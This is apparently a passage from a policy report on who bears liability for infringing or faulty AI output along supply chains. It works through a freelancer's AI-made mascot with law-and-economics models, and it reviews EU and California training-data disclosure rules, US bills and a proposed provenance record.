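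The agency also needs a detector, which usually has to come from the developer because the developer holds the key. A detector for one company's watermark will normally miss another company's output, so not finding a watermark does not show that a person did the work.

Signed records and watermarks can show where an output came from, but not what the model was trained on. A generator trained on pirated drawings can sign its pictures as validly as one trained on licensed drawings. The records would help a freelancer prove which tool she used, for instance when her agency asks a developer to honour an indemnity.

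### What gets lost between suppliers

When tools can't answer its questions, an intermediary has to ask its suppliers. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues tested how accurate one kind of answer remains as it passes along the supply chain. In their example, an employer must explain why its AI hiring tool rejected somebody, but the tool relies on other firms' models, perhaps one that reads CVs and another that scores references. The employer cannot look inside those models, so each supplier sends a simplified account of how its model's output changes when the input changes slightly, and the employer combines these accounts into one explanation.

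The researchers simulated such chains with small neural networks and compared the combined explanation with one from somebody who could examine the whole system. In 50 trials of 100 cases each, the two explanations agreed less when the chain was longer and when each firm relied on more suppliers. Advice based on the combined explanation was also worse, because an applicant who followed it would have had to change more about herself to get a different result.

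They also proved a limit on how bad the error can get in a single line of *d* models, each of which feeds the next:

expected error ≤ C^(d−1) × E + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

Here E is the error in the explanation from the supplier furthest away. C and K depend on how strongly the models react to their inputs and how rough the suppliers' estimates are. If C is 2, the error can reach 2E + K in a chain of two models and 8E + 7K in a chain of four. The limit grows this fast only if C is greater than 1, but the researchers showed that a chain can reach it.

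The employer could avoid the problem by querying its suppliers' models directly, with hundreds or thousands of test cases for each explanation. That might cost many times as much, and the researchers assume firms would rarely do it.

The result does not apply to every message. These explanations are numerical estimates, and rounding errors build up when firms combine them. A statement like "We licensed every picture" does not become less precise as firms repeat it, though any of them can leave it out, as Cursor did with the name Kimi. The experiment is more relevant to the integrator with the medication app when it tries to find out why its supplier's model confused two doses.

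In a second experiment, the same researchers trained more than 10,000 models to tell land birds from water birds. They first built base models that had to treat pictures with land and water backgrounds equally, then fine-tuned them for new users. The stricter the rule on the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned versions lost when they were made fair too. An integrator can therefore inherit limits from choices its supplier never mentioned, and may notice only that its own product is harder to improve than expected.

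The length of real chains is harder to establish. Cen and colleagues mapped the industry from public documents and counted the organisations within two steps of each supplier. Counting only firms that supply goods or services to each other, they found 852 within two steps of OpenAI and 1,019 within two steps of Google. ByteDance, for example, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The count stops at two steps, but if a freelancer used such a service for an agency, the agency's client would be at least four steps from the developer.

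The records behind the map seem fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources that were no longer available and one gave the wrong status for a deal. The best-connected tenth of companies on the map account for about 80% of the links between companies, so a few developers could answer the same question for thousands of firms.

### What an hour of checking can catch

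Suppose the freelancer with the €400 job spends an hour on checks. At €40 an hour, that costs her a tenth of the fee, which seems about as much as a client could expect. The table shows what she could catch in an hour on this job or others of a similar size.

| Defect | What she can do | Would it catch the defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented book, quotation or statistic | Look each one up | Almost always |
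| Copy of a famous character | Look at it, then run an image search | Usually |
| Copy of an obscure character | Run the same image search | Only if the original is online and looks much the same |
| Long passage copied from the web | Run a plagiarism check | Usually, but not if the model has paraphrased it |
| Copied code | Switch on the tool's filter | Often, but less so once the names in the code have changed |
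| Faulty code | Run it with normal and odd inputs | Common faults, but rarely unusual ones |
| Clone of a little-known voice | Ask the supplier for the speaker's consent | Only if the supplier answers honestly |
| Too little human work for copyright | Compare her drafts with the AI's output | Yes, as far as the law is clear |
| Unlicensed training data | Read what the developer has published | Almost never |

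An intermediary can catch most of the defects that are visible in the work itself, but even a week's work would not tell her whether her image generator had learned from a particular illustrator's drawings. An image search for an obscure character is worth ten minutes because it sometimes works, and a search that finds nothing should still count in her favour.

The agency can afford more checking because it bills €8,000 for the same mascot. An hour of checking at the same rate would cost it half a percent of that price. If a lawyer charged €500 to search trademark registers and look for similar characters, that would be more than the freelancer's whole fee but only about 6% of the agency's bill.

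## Which party can prevent the harm and pay for it

Economists who study accident law look for the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply, then check whether it has enough assets for the threat of paying damages to affect its behavior. For example, a freelancer's image searches may miss a copy that the AI developer could have blocked for a few cents.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and the precautions against them. Spending €100 to prevent a €20 loss wastes €80. He called the party who can reduce that combined cost most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider."

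In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that judges decide only which party was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The judge would not have to decide whether a precaution was worth taking, because the party bearing the loss could decide that for itself. The ability to act matters as much as knowledge. An illustrator, for example, knows her own character better than anyone but cannot stop a model from drawing it.

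The 1970 book describes a way to find the cheapest cost avoider by imagining that the loss falls on somebody at random and asking whom that person would most profitably "bribe" to behave more safely. If illustrators had to bear the loss from every copy of their work, they would do better to pay one developer for a filter than to pay thousands of freelancers to run searches.

*Neologisms Revisited* (Calabresi, 2005) lists four ways to reduce accident costs: ban the dangerous conduct, make careless people pay, put the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, or put it on the "best briber", whoever is best placed to find the cheapest cost avoider and pay it to act. In theory each can work perfectly, but a ban requires the authorities to know the most and the best briber approach requires them to know the least. Calabresi thought that only evidence could show which works best in a given field. In the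 mascot's chain, the best briber might be a large agency or a marketplace like Fiverr, which could press a developer for better filters when no single freelancer could.

Calabresi admitted that his book had dismissed fault liability too quickly, though he still doubted it. He pointed out that if people weighed costs as the fault system expects, courts would hardly ever find anyone careless. He also compared accidents with ordinary business losses. When a shoe shop fails, the owner loses the money whether or not she should have seen it coming. That comparison supports making sellers pay regardless of fault, but it applies equally well to developers.

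### The Hand formula

The usual test for carelessness in economics comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Someone who skips a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the comparison should be with that part:

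B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Hand himself doubted that anyone could put reliable numbers on these things.

The formula can mislead when either of two people could prevent the same harm. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine an accident that would cost $100. The person who causes it could prevent it for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If victims who fail to protect themselves lose their claims, the first person can save the $5 and rely on the victim to spend the $50. Nobody gets hurt, but prevention costs $45 more than necessary. A developer who expects courts to blame freelancers for skipping image searches has a similar reason to leave out a filter.

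### The mascot in figures

These figures are invented, since no study has measured how often AI-made mascots infringe. Suppose 0.5% do and each infringement costs €40,000. The expected loss is then €200 a mascot.

The freelancer can run searches that take €60 worth of her time and cut the chance of harm by 40%. The searches save €80 on average, which is more than they cost, so under the Hand formula she would be negligent to skip them.

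The developer can add a filter that costs two cents a mascot and cuts the chance of harm by 70%. This reduces the expected loss by €140, to €60. The freelancer's searches, which cost €60, would then save only 40% of the remaining loss, or €24, so they would no longer be worth doing.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €200 | €200 |
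| Freelancer's searches | €60 | €120 | €180 |
| Developer's filter | €0.02 | €60 | €60.02 |
| Both | €60.02 | €36 | €96.02 |

The last row probably overstates how much the searches help, because it assumes that they catch 40% of whatever gets past the filter. The filter and the searches both work best on famous characters, so they would often catch the same copies.

### A freelancer with €5,000

A precaution may be worth its cost to society but not to the person who has to pay for it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the classic explanation. People are judgment proof if they cannot pay in full what they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because she cannot lose more than she has.

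Suppose the freelancer owns €5,000 and has no insurance. Her expected liability is 0.5% of €5,000, or €25 a mascot. The searches would cut that by €10 and cost her €60, so she skips them, even though they would save €80 overall.

The liability rule determines how much she must own before she has reason to search. If she must pay regardless of fault, searching only makes it less likely that she will have to pay, so it is worthwhile once she owns €30,000. Under fault liability, searching means she doesn't have to pay at all, so she will search once she owns €12,000. Shavell proved the general result that fault liability leads people to take proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does.

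A freelancer with €20,000 falls between the two thresholds. Under strict liability she doesn't search, and if her mascot infringes, the rights holder can collect the €20,000. Under fault liability she does search, so fewer mascots infringe, but the rights holder collects nothing from her when one does.

Shavell assumed that taking care requires effort rather than money. A later reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability produces more care than fault liability if care costs money. The correction is tiny with the mascot's figures. If she paid somebody else €60 to search, her threshold would fall by about €90 under strict liability and would not change under fault liability.

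People with little to lose also have little reason to insure. Full cover would cost the freelancer at least €200 a mascot, and €175 of that would pay for losses she could not have paid herself. A law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell found that compulsory insurance leads to proper care if insurers can see how careful their customers are and adjust the premium to match, but can make people less careful if insurers cannot do this. An insurer could ask a freelancer for her saved searches, but it would struggle to tell how closely she had looked at the results.

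A law could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude people with few assets who should be allowed to work. Under such a rule, only freelancers with €40,000 could sell mascots, even though the average loss is €200.

Liability can also extend to a richer party who controls the work, as when employers are liable for what their staff do. An agency with more than €40,000 to lose would pay the freelancer €60 to run searches that save it €80. The total would fall from €200 to €180, still three times the total with the filter alone.

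### The rules compared

The next table applies five rules to the freelancer with €5,000. It assumes the developer can pay, everyone knows the figures, and the owner discovers every copy and wins in court. The total is the expected loss plus the cost of precautions.

| Rule | Filter? | Searches? | Total per mascot | What the owner collects for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer pays regardless of fault | No | No | €200 | €5,000 |
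| Freelancer pays if careless | No | No | €200 | €5,000 |
| Freelancer or developer pays if careless | Yes | No | €60 | Nothing |
| Developer pays regardless of fault | Yes | No | €60 | €40,000 |
| Owner can claim from either, and the developer bears the loss in the end | Yes | No | €60, plus legal costs | €40,000 |

Three rules lead to the filter being used, and they differ mainly in who bears the remaining €60. If only careless parties pay, the illustrators bear it. Shavell notes that fault liability also leads careful people to do too much of a risky activity, because they never pay for the harm that care does not prevent. Here, that would mean too many AI mascots.

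Recourse adds an average of €9 in legal costs per mascot if the owner's claim passes through two further disputes, at €3,000 each, before it reaches the developer. That seems a fair price for letting the owner sue whoever she can find.

The bigger danger is recourse in the other direction, where the reseller reimburses the developer. If an agency with plenty of money has promised to do this, the developer recovers its full loss and has no reason to add the filter. The agency pays for searches instead, and the total cost is €180. The same promise from the freelancer with €5,000 does less damage, because the developer would still lose €35,000 on each claim and would install the filter to avoid that loss.

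The developer would have reason to use the filter even if it bore only a small share of the loss. The filter costs two cents and saves €140, so the developer would break even if it paid one seven-thousandth of each claim. The freelancer's searches cost nearly as much as they save, so she would need to bear three-quarters of the loss before making them. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), firms that bear only part of the harm check too little, and they stop checking as their share falls towards zero.

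That supports giving a share of the loss to everyone who could usefully act, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. It is also a reason to doubt duties without penalties. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that the laws, codes and judgments it reviewed spread copyright duties along the AI chain but don't consistently specify the consequences of ignoring them.

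### When the answer changes

If the freelancer asks for a mouse "like Mickey" and the chance of infringement rises to 50%, the expected loss rises to €20,000. She can remove most of it by changing her prompt, which costs nothing, while the developer's filter may miss a character she has described without naming. That makes her the cheapest cost avoider. Her lack of money also matters less, because an expected liability of €2,500 is enough reason to take a free precaution. If the developer had to pay regardless, she would have no financial reason to change the prompt.

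Two recent proposals reach a similar result. Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would shift responsibility towards a user or intermediary whose instructions dominated the output, though the company would remain liable if its safeguards were inadequate. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act on someone's account, would make account holders responsible if they give fraudulent instructions or knowingly override required warnings.

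Other changes to the figures matter as well:

- *The filter is weak.* If it removes less than a quarter of the risk, as it might for obscure characters, the freelancer's searches are worth making too. A rule under which the developer pays unless the freelancer was careless could give both of them a reason to act, provided she has enough to lose.
- *Copies are rarer.* At one infringing mascot in a thousand, the searches save €16 and nobody should make them. The filter still saves €28.
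- *Most pictures are never sold.* If the filter runs on every picture and only one in a thousand becomes a mascot, it costs €20 a mascot instead of two cents. It is still much the cheapest precaution, but the developer would now have to bear a seventh of the loss before installing it.
- *The freelancer runs a downloaded model and can switch the filter off.* Leaving it on is then the cheapest precaution, and only she can take it.

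In the medication case, who should prevent the harm depends on how many firms use the model. Suppose only one app uses it, the app has 10,000 users, and wrong doses cause an expected loss of €10 a year for each user. The integrator could prevent 90% of the harm by checking doses against an official list, which would cost €5,000 a year, or 50 cents a user. The developer could prevent 30% through better training, which would cost €500,000, or €50 a user. The integrator should therefore check the doses, and the developer should do nothing.

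But if 200 similar apps use the same model, the training costs only 25 cents a user. Each app's list has already cut the expected loss to €1, and training would prevent 30% of that, or 30 cents, which is slightly more than it costs. No single integrator would pay for it, because it would bear the full €500,000 and get a two-hundredth of the benefit.

### Models of AI supply chains

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with one developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains over its fee, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell. The firms bear the cost of accidents and the developer does not.

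The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, since bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit. The firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. If the developer spends more, the firms spend less, but total safety does not fall.

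Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents and gets a similar outcome, because the developer will not accept a fee that fails to cover its liability. Companies that can bargain and pay will shift the cost between them, so it matters less which of them the law makes liable first. A freelancer on a standard subscription cannot bargain, and if she owns only €5,000 she cannot pay either, so the choice of rule matters more for her than for the travel agencies.

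In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but a standard that is too strict can make firms give up the AI or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy mentions earlier work by Laufer and colleagues in which weak safety rules backfire, which they do not do in Tsoy's model, so the result depends on how a model represents costs and competition. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that the firms are alike.

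*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models a platform whose frontline staff use its AI, and adds queues. Liability can make staff more careful, but they may then see fewer patients. The freelancer faces a similar tradeoff, because the €60 includes her time but not the delay to her next client.

There is much less evidence from real companies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found little evidence on whether or how EU liability rules had changed what companies do. The new Product Liability Directive is too recent for there to be any.

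### Paying from a common fund

When several firms contributed to a harm and nobody can tell how much each contributed, a fund can pay the victim without determining each firm's share. Hilbert suggests three American models for such a fund.

- Under the Superfund law on polluted sites, each contributor is liable for its share of the clean-up, and it is up to the contributor to prove otherwise.
- A tax on every dose of vaccine pays for injuries. About 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.
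- Operators of nuclear power stations have to contribute to a common pool of insurance.

Hilbert sees funds like these as an addition to fault liability, not a replacement for it.

With a levy on AI pictures, modelled on the vaccine tax, the mascot's owner would not need to find out which model generated it. If one picture in a thousand becomes a mascot, and the expected loss after filtering is €60 a mascot, the levy would have to raise six cents a picture, plus the cost of running the fund. But the fund could not relax the rules on proof as easily as the vaccine programme does, because if it paid for resemblance alone, it would compensate some illustrators whose work nobody had copied.

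A flat levy would also give developers little reason to add filters, because they would pay the same with or without them. The fund could instead base each developer's rate on its record. If a developer without a filter paid 20 cents a picture and one with a filter paid six, a two-cent filter would cut the levy by 14 cents. But the fund would again need to know which model produced which picture, at least often enough to set the rates.

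Private insurers could set such rates instead, but only if developers face liability to insure against. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can press companies to be careful only to the extent that the companies are liable. If insurers prove good at reducing a certain kind of harm, that is a reason to make developers liable for it.

### Prices and access

Developers object that they would pass the cost on, and they would. With these figures, it would come to about eight cents a picture, six for claims and two for the filter, so someone who makes 100 pictures a month would pay €8 more a month. That seems unfair to people who only make birthday cards, so a developer might charge only those who sell their pictures. This would add about €80 to the cost of a €400 mascot, or €32 if only one unfiltered mascot in a thousand infringes.

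The higher price is partly intended. Without the filter, the average mascot causes €200 of damage that its price does not include, and illustrators bear most of it. A liable developer would prevent €140 of that damage and charge for the remaining €60.

The risk that developers restrict access, or leave the market as in Tsoy's model, is harder to dismiss. Large developers would cope better than small ones. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) argues that legal uncertainty already favours companies with big legal teams, and that the largest are signing exclusive deals for content that used to be open to everyone. A start-up with €1 million would itself become judgment proof after paying 25 claims of €40,000. Filters can also block pictures that don't infringe, which wastes users' time.

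A developer could bear part of the loss instead of all of it. If it paid a quarter of each claim, it would save €35 a mascot by running a filter that costs €20, so it would still run the filter. Claims would add €15 to the price instead of €60. The agency, its insurer or a fund would have to pay the mascot's owner the other €30,000.

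## Disclosures that would let intermediaries act responsibly

The freelancer makes her choices before anyone complains that the mascot infringes, however the law divides the cost. She picks an image generator, decides whether it suits the job, checks the picture and tells the agency what she did. If a claim arrives, she also has to know whom to contact.

A freelancer needs different facts for different decisions. When she picks a generator, she needs to know where its training pictures came from and whether the developer will defend her against a claim. She might insist on good answers for a cereal brand but not for a school poster. If she knew that a model tends to copy cartoon characters, she would know to look for them in its output. The agency needs the generator's name and a description of what she changed by hand, because an indemnity, an insurance claim or the client's copyright may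 depend on them.

Laws in the EU and California already require developers to publish some information about their training data. Two bills in Congress would add to these requirements, and Stanford's transparency index scores what developers choose to disclose.

| Disclosure | What a freelancer could learn from it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Broad types of source, with some names of datasets and websites | A model or a family of models |
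| California's AB 2013 | Broad types of source, and whether the developer bought or licensed data | An AI system, or all of a company's systems |
| TRAIN Act (a bill) | Nothing directly, since only copyright owners could ask | One owner's works in a model's training data |
| CLEAR Act (a bill) | Which copyrighted works a developer reports having used | A model |
| Stanford's transparency index | How open the developer is | A company |

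None of these describes a particular picture, so the freelancer has to record those details herself. The index is the quickest to consult and the least specific. She can see from the scores, 14 for Midjourney and 95 for IBM, that IBM answers more questions. But a developer could score well by openly describing data it had no right to use.

### The EU's summary of training content

Developers of free models also have to publish the summary of training data that the EU requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. How much a developer has to reveal depends on where the data came from.

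| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets (more than 3% of the public data of that kind) | Names and links |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, pictures, sound or video |
| Private datasets from other suppliers | Names only if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
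| Websites that the developer scraped | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |

The Commission reasons that developers need to reveal little about licensed data because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know what they licensed. Freelancers who resell AI output did not sign those contracts, so they lack that information. A developer that licensed one small photo library gives the same "yes" when asked about licensed data as one that licensed everything, and neither has to publish the proportions.

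The list of websites leaves out the sites of the people who most need it. A developer that scraped two million sites would list only the 200,000 that supplied the most content, so it would almost certainly omit an illustrator's own site with 60 drawings. A small developer has to list only 5% of the sites or 1,000, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted site. Developers do not have to name individual works, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, does not check whether a particular work was in the data.

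Midjourney trained its image generator on more than a billion images. Developers should list sites in the form "example.com", but Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives only the endings ".com, .org, and .net" and mentions "other global sites". Midjourney names no public dataset. It also withholds the names of its crawlers, the programs that collect pages from the web, because it says its deals are confidential.

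Adobe says in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Firefly Image Model 5 that it used licensed pictures, the public dataset OpenImages v7, and a limited number of public-domain pictures from sites such as Flickr, and that it did not crawl the web. It also used private datasets that it bought but does not name, and pictures generated by its own models.

A freelancer could reasonably choose Firefly for the cereal mascot on this evidence. She would also learn that Midjourney trains on what its users type and upload, while Adobe says it did not train this Firefly model on such data. That could settle the choice if the client's new product is still secret.

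### What the grades measure

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin lists 80 European summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency* and grades 64 of them from A+ to F. Midjourney has a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Adobe Firefly a C+ and a B+, and OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 a C+ and a D+. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none, including the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

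In the grading method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), an assessor answers up to 242 questions about a summary, such as whether the developer gave a contact address, and gives each answer a full point, half a point or nothing. Important questions count for more. A second assessor then checks the scores.

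The grade therefore measures how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI, an Israeli developer, got good marks for an image model it says it trained only on licensed data, which requires few answers on the form. A developer that clearly described a collection of pirated drawings could also get good marks. If the freelancer can find the developer's answers, she will learn more from them than from the grade.

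Finding developers' training-data summaries can take a while. When the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39, some of them by accident. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the models' documentation. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition, so an illustrator could not check whether her site was in it. Some wrote only that they "may use" a particular safeguard.

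The summaries may improve now that the AI Office can fine a developer for vague answers, by up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The freelancer cannot use the complaints procedure for firms that build on a model, but a separate tool lets any person or company report a suspected breach, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

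### California's law and the challenge to it

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary has twelve topics. The most useful to a freelancer are who supplied or owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include protected material, and when the developer collected them. As in Europe, developers do not have to list individual works.

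Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* describes the company's sources as content from the public web and public repositories, and non-public data from third parties and users. OpenAI's California summary groups the data for all its systems together, so a freelancer cannot tell the image generator's sources from the chatbot's.

The Californian law may also apply to some integrators. It treats a firm that substantially modifies an AI system for public use as a developer, and fine-tuning can count if it materially changes what the system does. The law has no exemption for small firms. If the maker of the medication app fine-tuned its model and offered the app in California, it might have to publish a summary even though it does not know what data the original developer used. Under the European template, such a firm only has to describe the data it added and name the model it started from.

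xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

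A federal appeals court heard the company's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions could stay open for years. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling could endanger other disclosure laws too.

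The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports California, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that such laws help consumers make informed decisions. A freelancer comparing two image generators is one such consumer, though the summaries would have to be more precise than Midjourney's to help her much.

### Two bills in Congress

The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work get a subpoena for the developer's records from a court clerk. If the developer refused to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work. The mascot's owner could request a subpoena, but the freelancer could not. The records might still help her if they showed that the character was never in the training data, because that would undermine the claim that she had copied it.

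The CLEAR Act would require developers to notify the US Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they had used before releasing a model, and the office would publish the notices. Before delivering a mascot, a freelancer could then look up a character she suspected it resembled, but not one she had never heard of. The notices would also give her little guidance on famous characters, which are probably in the training data of almost every large image model. The CLEAR Act, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

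### Records that travel with a product

A summary on a developer's website is no use to a client that does not know which model it has bought. The "model dependencies" entry in the European form can help. Getty Images (2026) sells an image generator under its own name, but its summary lists Bria Fibo Lite as the underlying model and refers to Bria's own summary. A designer using the Getty tool can trace the model this way in a few minutes. Customers of Cursor's Composer 2 could not trace its underlying model this way on launch day.

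The software bill of materials is a better way to carry such facts, and its two main machine-readable formats can now describe AI models. Since 2023, CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, has let firms list models as components and describe each model's training datasets, intended uses and limitations. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate fields for models and datasets in 2024. If a model turned out to be faulty, an integrator with 20 products could search their bills of materials to find which ones contain that model.

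Many of these fields are optional, so a valid list may contain little more than the model's name. The lists also suit the medication app much better than the mascot, because a picture file has no bill of materials. The nearest equivalent for a picture is a C2PA record.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, addresses an earlier step in the chain. Its data provenance standards, published in 2024, define a common label for datasets that covers where the data came from, how it was collected and what its licence allows. A developer that bought only labelled datasets could describe its training data quickly and accurately. The standards help less with scraped web pages, whose owners have not labelled them.

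Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by the composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, offers a simpler signal by certifying developers that do not train on copyrighted work without a licence. Bria was among the first companies it certified, in January 2024. A freelancer can read a certificate in seconds, and an agency could require one in its contracts. But the freelancer has to trust the certifier's checks, and a certified model can still produce an image that resembles a character absent from its training data.

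### When a customer needs the model's name

In December 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to obtain some of this information from suppliers when they buy large language models. The minimum includes the developer's acceptable use rules, a document describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad output. A contractor that resells someone else's model has to get most of this from the developer.

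The memo is meant to keep political bias out of federal AI, so a contractor could comply with it without learning how the developer obtained its data. The memo also does not cover typical image generators.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, went further in a draft contract clause published in March 2026. Contractors would have to disclose the AI systems they used, use only American ones, and make sure that their suppliers followed the rules, even though those suppliers had not signed the contract. An integrator that did not know which model was inside a tool it had bought could not honestly promise this.

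The question became more pressing in November 2026, when the Republican chairs of two House committees reported on Chinese open models in American products, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the use of these models a security risk and recommended barring them from federal contract work.

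If the government adopted that recommendation, a freelance programmer who used Composer 2 on a federal project could put the contract at risk without having heard of Moonshot AI. Whether or not the suspicion of Chinese models is justified, a contractor can comply only if it knows which model a tool is built on.

An intermediary whose supplier will not name the model can look for clues in public documents. The AI supply chain map by Cen and colleagues lets users look up a company's reported suppliers and customers, each with a link to the original document. Finding no relationship listed there proves little, because the map misses private deals.

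### A minimum record

A record with seven fields would cover the freelancer's decisions. No party in the chain can fill in every field, so each would add what it knows and pass the rest on unchanged.

| Field | What someone can do with it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Look up the developer's published summary, or find every product affected by a fault | The freelancer names the tool; its supplier names the model underneath |
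| Legal basis of the training data, by category | Choose a tool that suits the job | The developer |
| Known copying risks | Decide what to search for before delivery | The developer, and an integrator that has tested its own product |
| Filters active | Decide whether to add checks, and meet the conditions of an indemnity | Whoever runs the model |
| Indemnity, and whom it reaches | Decide who needs insurance | The developer's terms, plus whoever holds the account |
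| Contact for claims | Pass on a complaint in time and stop further copies | Every seller in the chain |
| Human edits | Claim copyright in the human part, and see whether the edits have ended an indemnity | The freelancer |

*Model and version.* The name of the service does not always identify the model. OpenAI, for example, has released both GPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare, with separate summaries. If the freelancer cannot see which version she used, she can give the date and time of use, and the developer should be able to identify the version from that.

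The developer would disclose its legal basis for using the training data. Five categories would cover most data: licensed, openly licensed or public domain, scraped, taken from users, and generated by other models. For scraped data, the developer would also state which rule it relies on, such as the EU's exception for text and data mining or "fair use" in the United States, a flexible defence to copyright claims. It is often unsettled whether such a rule protects the developer. By mid-2026 no American or European court had given a substantive judgment on liability for training on content scraped from the web, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*. The disclosure would show what the developer claims, and a cautious agency could avoid models trained on scraped data until the courts decide.

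*Known copying risks.* The European template has no field for these, though they may be the information a freelancer can use most directly. Clifford Chance, a law firm, considers pictures of fictional characters the riskiest kind of output. A developer could ask its model for a thousand each of superheroes, mice and robots without naming any character, then publish how many came out as recognisable characters. If 30 of the 1,000 mice did, a freelancer using the model to draw a mouse would know to check the result carefully.

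*Filters active.* An integrator that downloads a model may get it without the filters in the developer's own service, so it has to record which ones it has added. In a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, the judge noted that software filtered both users' prompts and Claude's responses. The authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. In the Munich case over song lyrics, the judges also distinguished OpenAI's models from the filters in ChatGPT.

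The indemnity entry should name the plan and the account holder. "Covered by the developer" could mislead the cereal company into thinking the indemnity extends to it.

Disclosures should include a contact who can act on a copyright complaint. The European summaries include contact details, but the representative listed there deals with the AI Act and may not handle such complaints.

The freelancer should describe their own edits to the AI output specifically, since "refined by hand" would not help a client show which parts a person created.

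### The mascot's record

In the earlier example, the freelancer used ChatGPT. Midjourney and Firefly make a better test because their developers' summaries differ so much. The table shows the record she could have sent the agency for each tool, assuming she redrew the ears and replaced the colours.

| Field | If she used Midjourney | If she used Firefly |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Midjourney V8.2 | Firefly Image Model 5 |
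| Legal basis of the training data | Scraped pictures (sites not named, legal basis not stated); licensed pictures; confidential deals; users' prompts and pictures; AI-generated pictures | Licensed and openly licensed pictures; public-domain pictures from sites such as Flickr; private datasets (not named); AI-generated pictures |
| Known copying risks | No test results in the summary; film studios are suing over famous characters | No test results in the summary |
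| Filters active | Unknown | Unknown |
| Indemnity, and whom it reaches | None that she knows of | None, unless her contract includes Adobe's indemnity |
| Contact for claims | Her own address, and Midjourney's EU representative | Her own address, and Adobe's EU representative |
| Human edits | Ears redrawn, colours replaced | Ears redrawn, colours replaced |

She already knows the tool and her own edits, and she could copy the rest from the developers' pages. If that took 15 minutes, her time would cost €10, or 2.5% of her fee.

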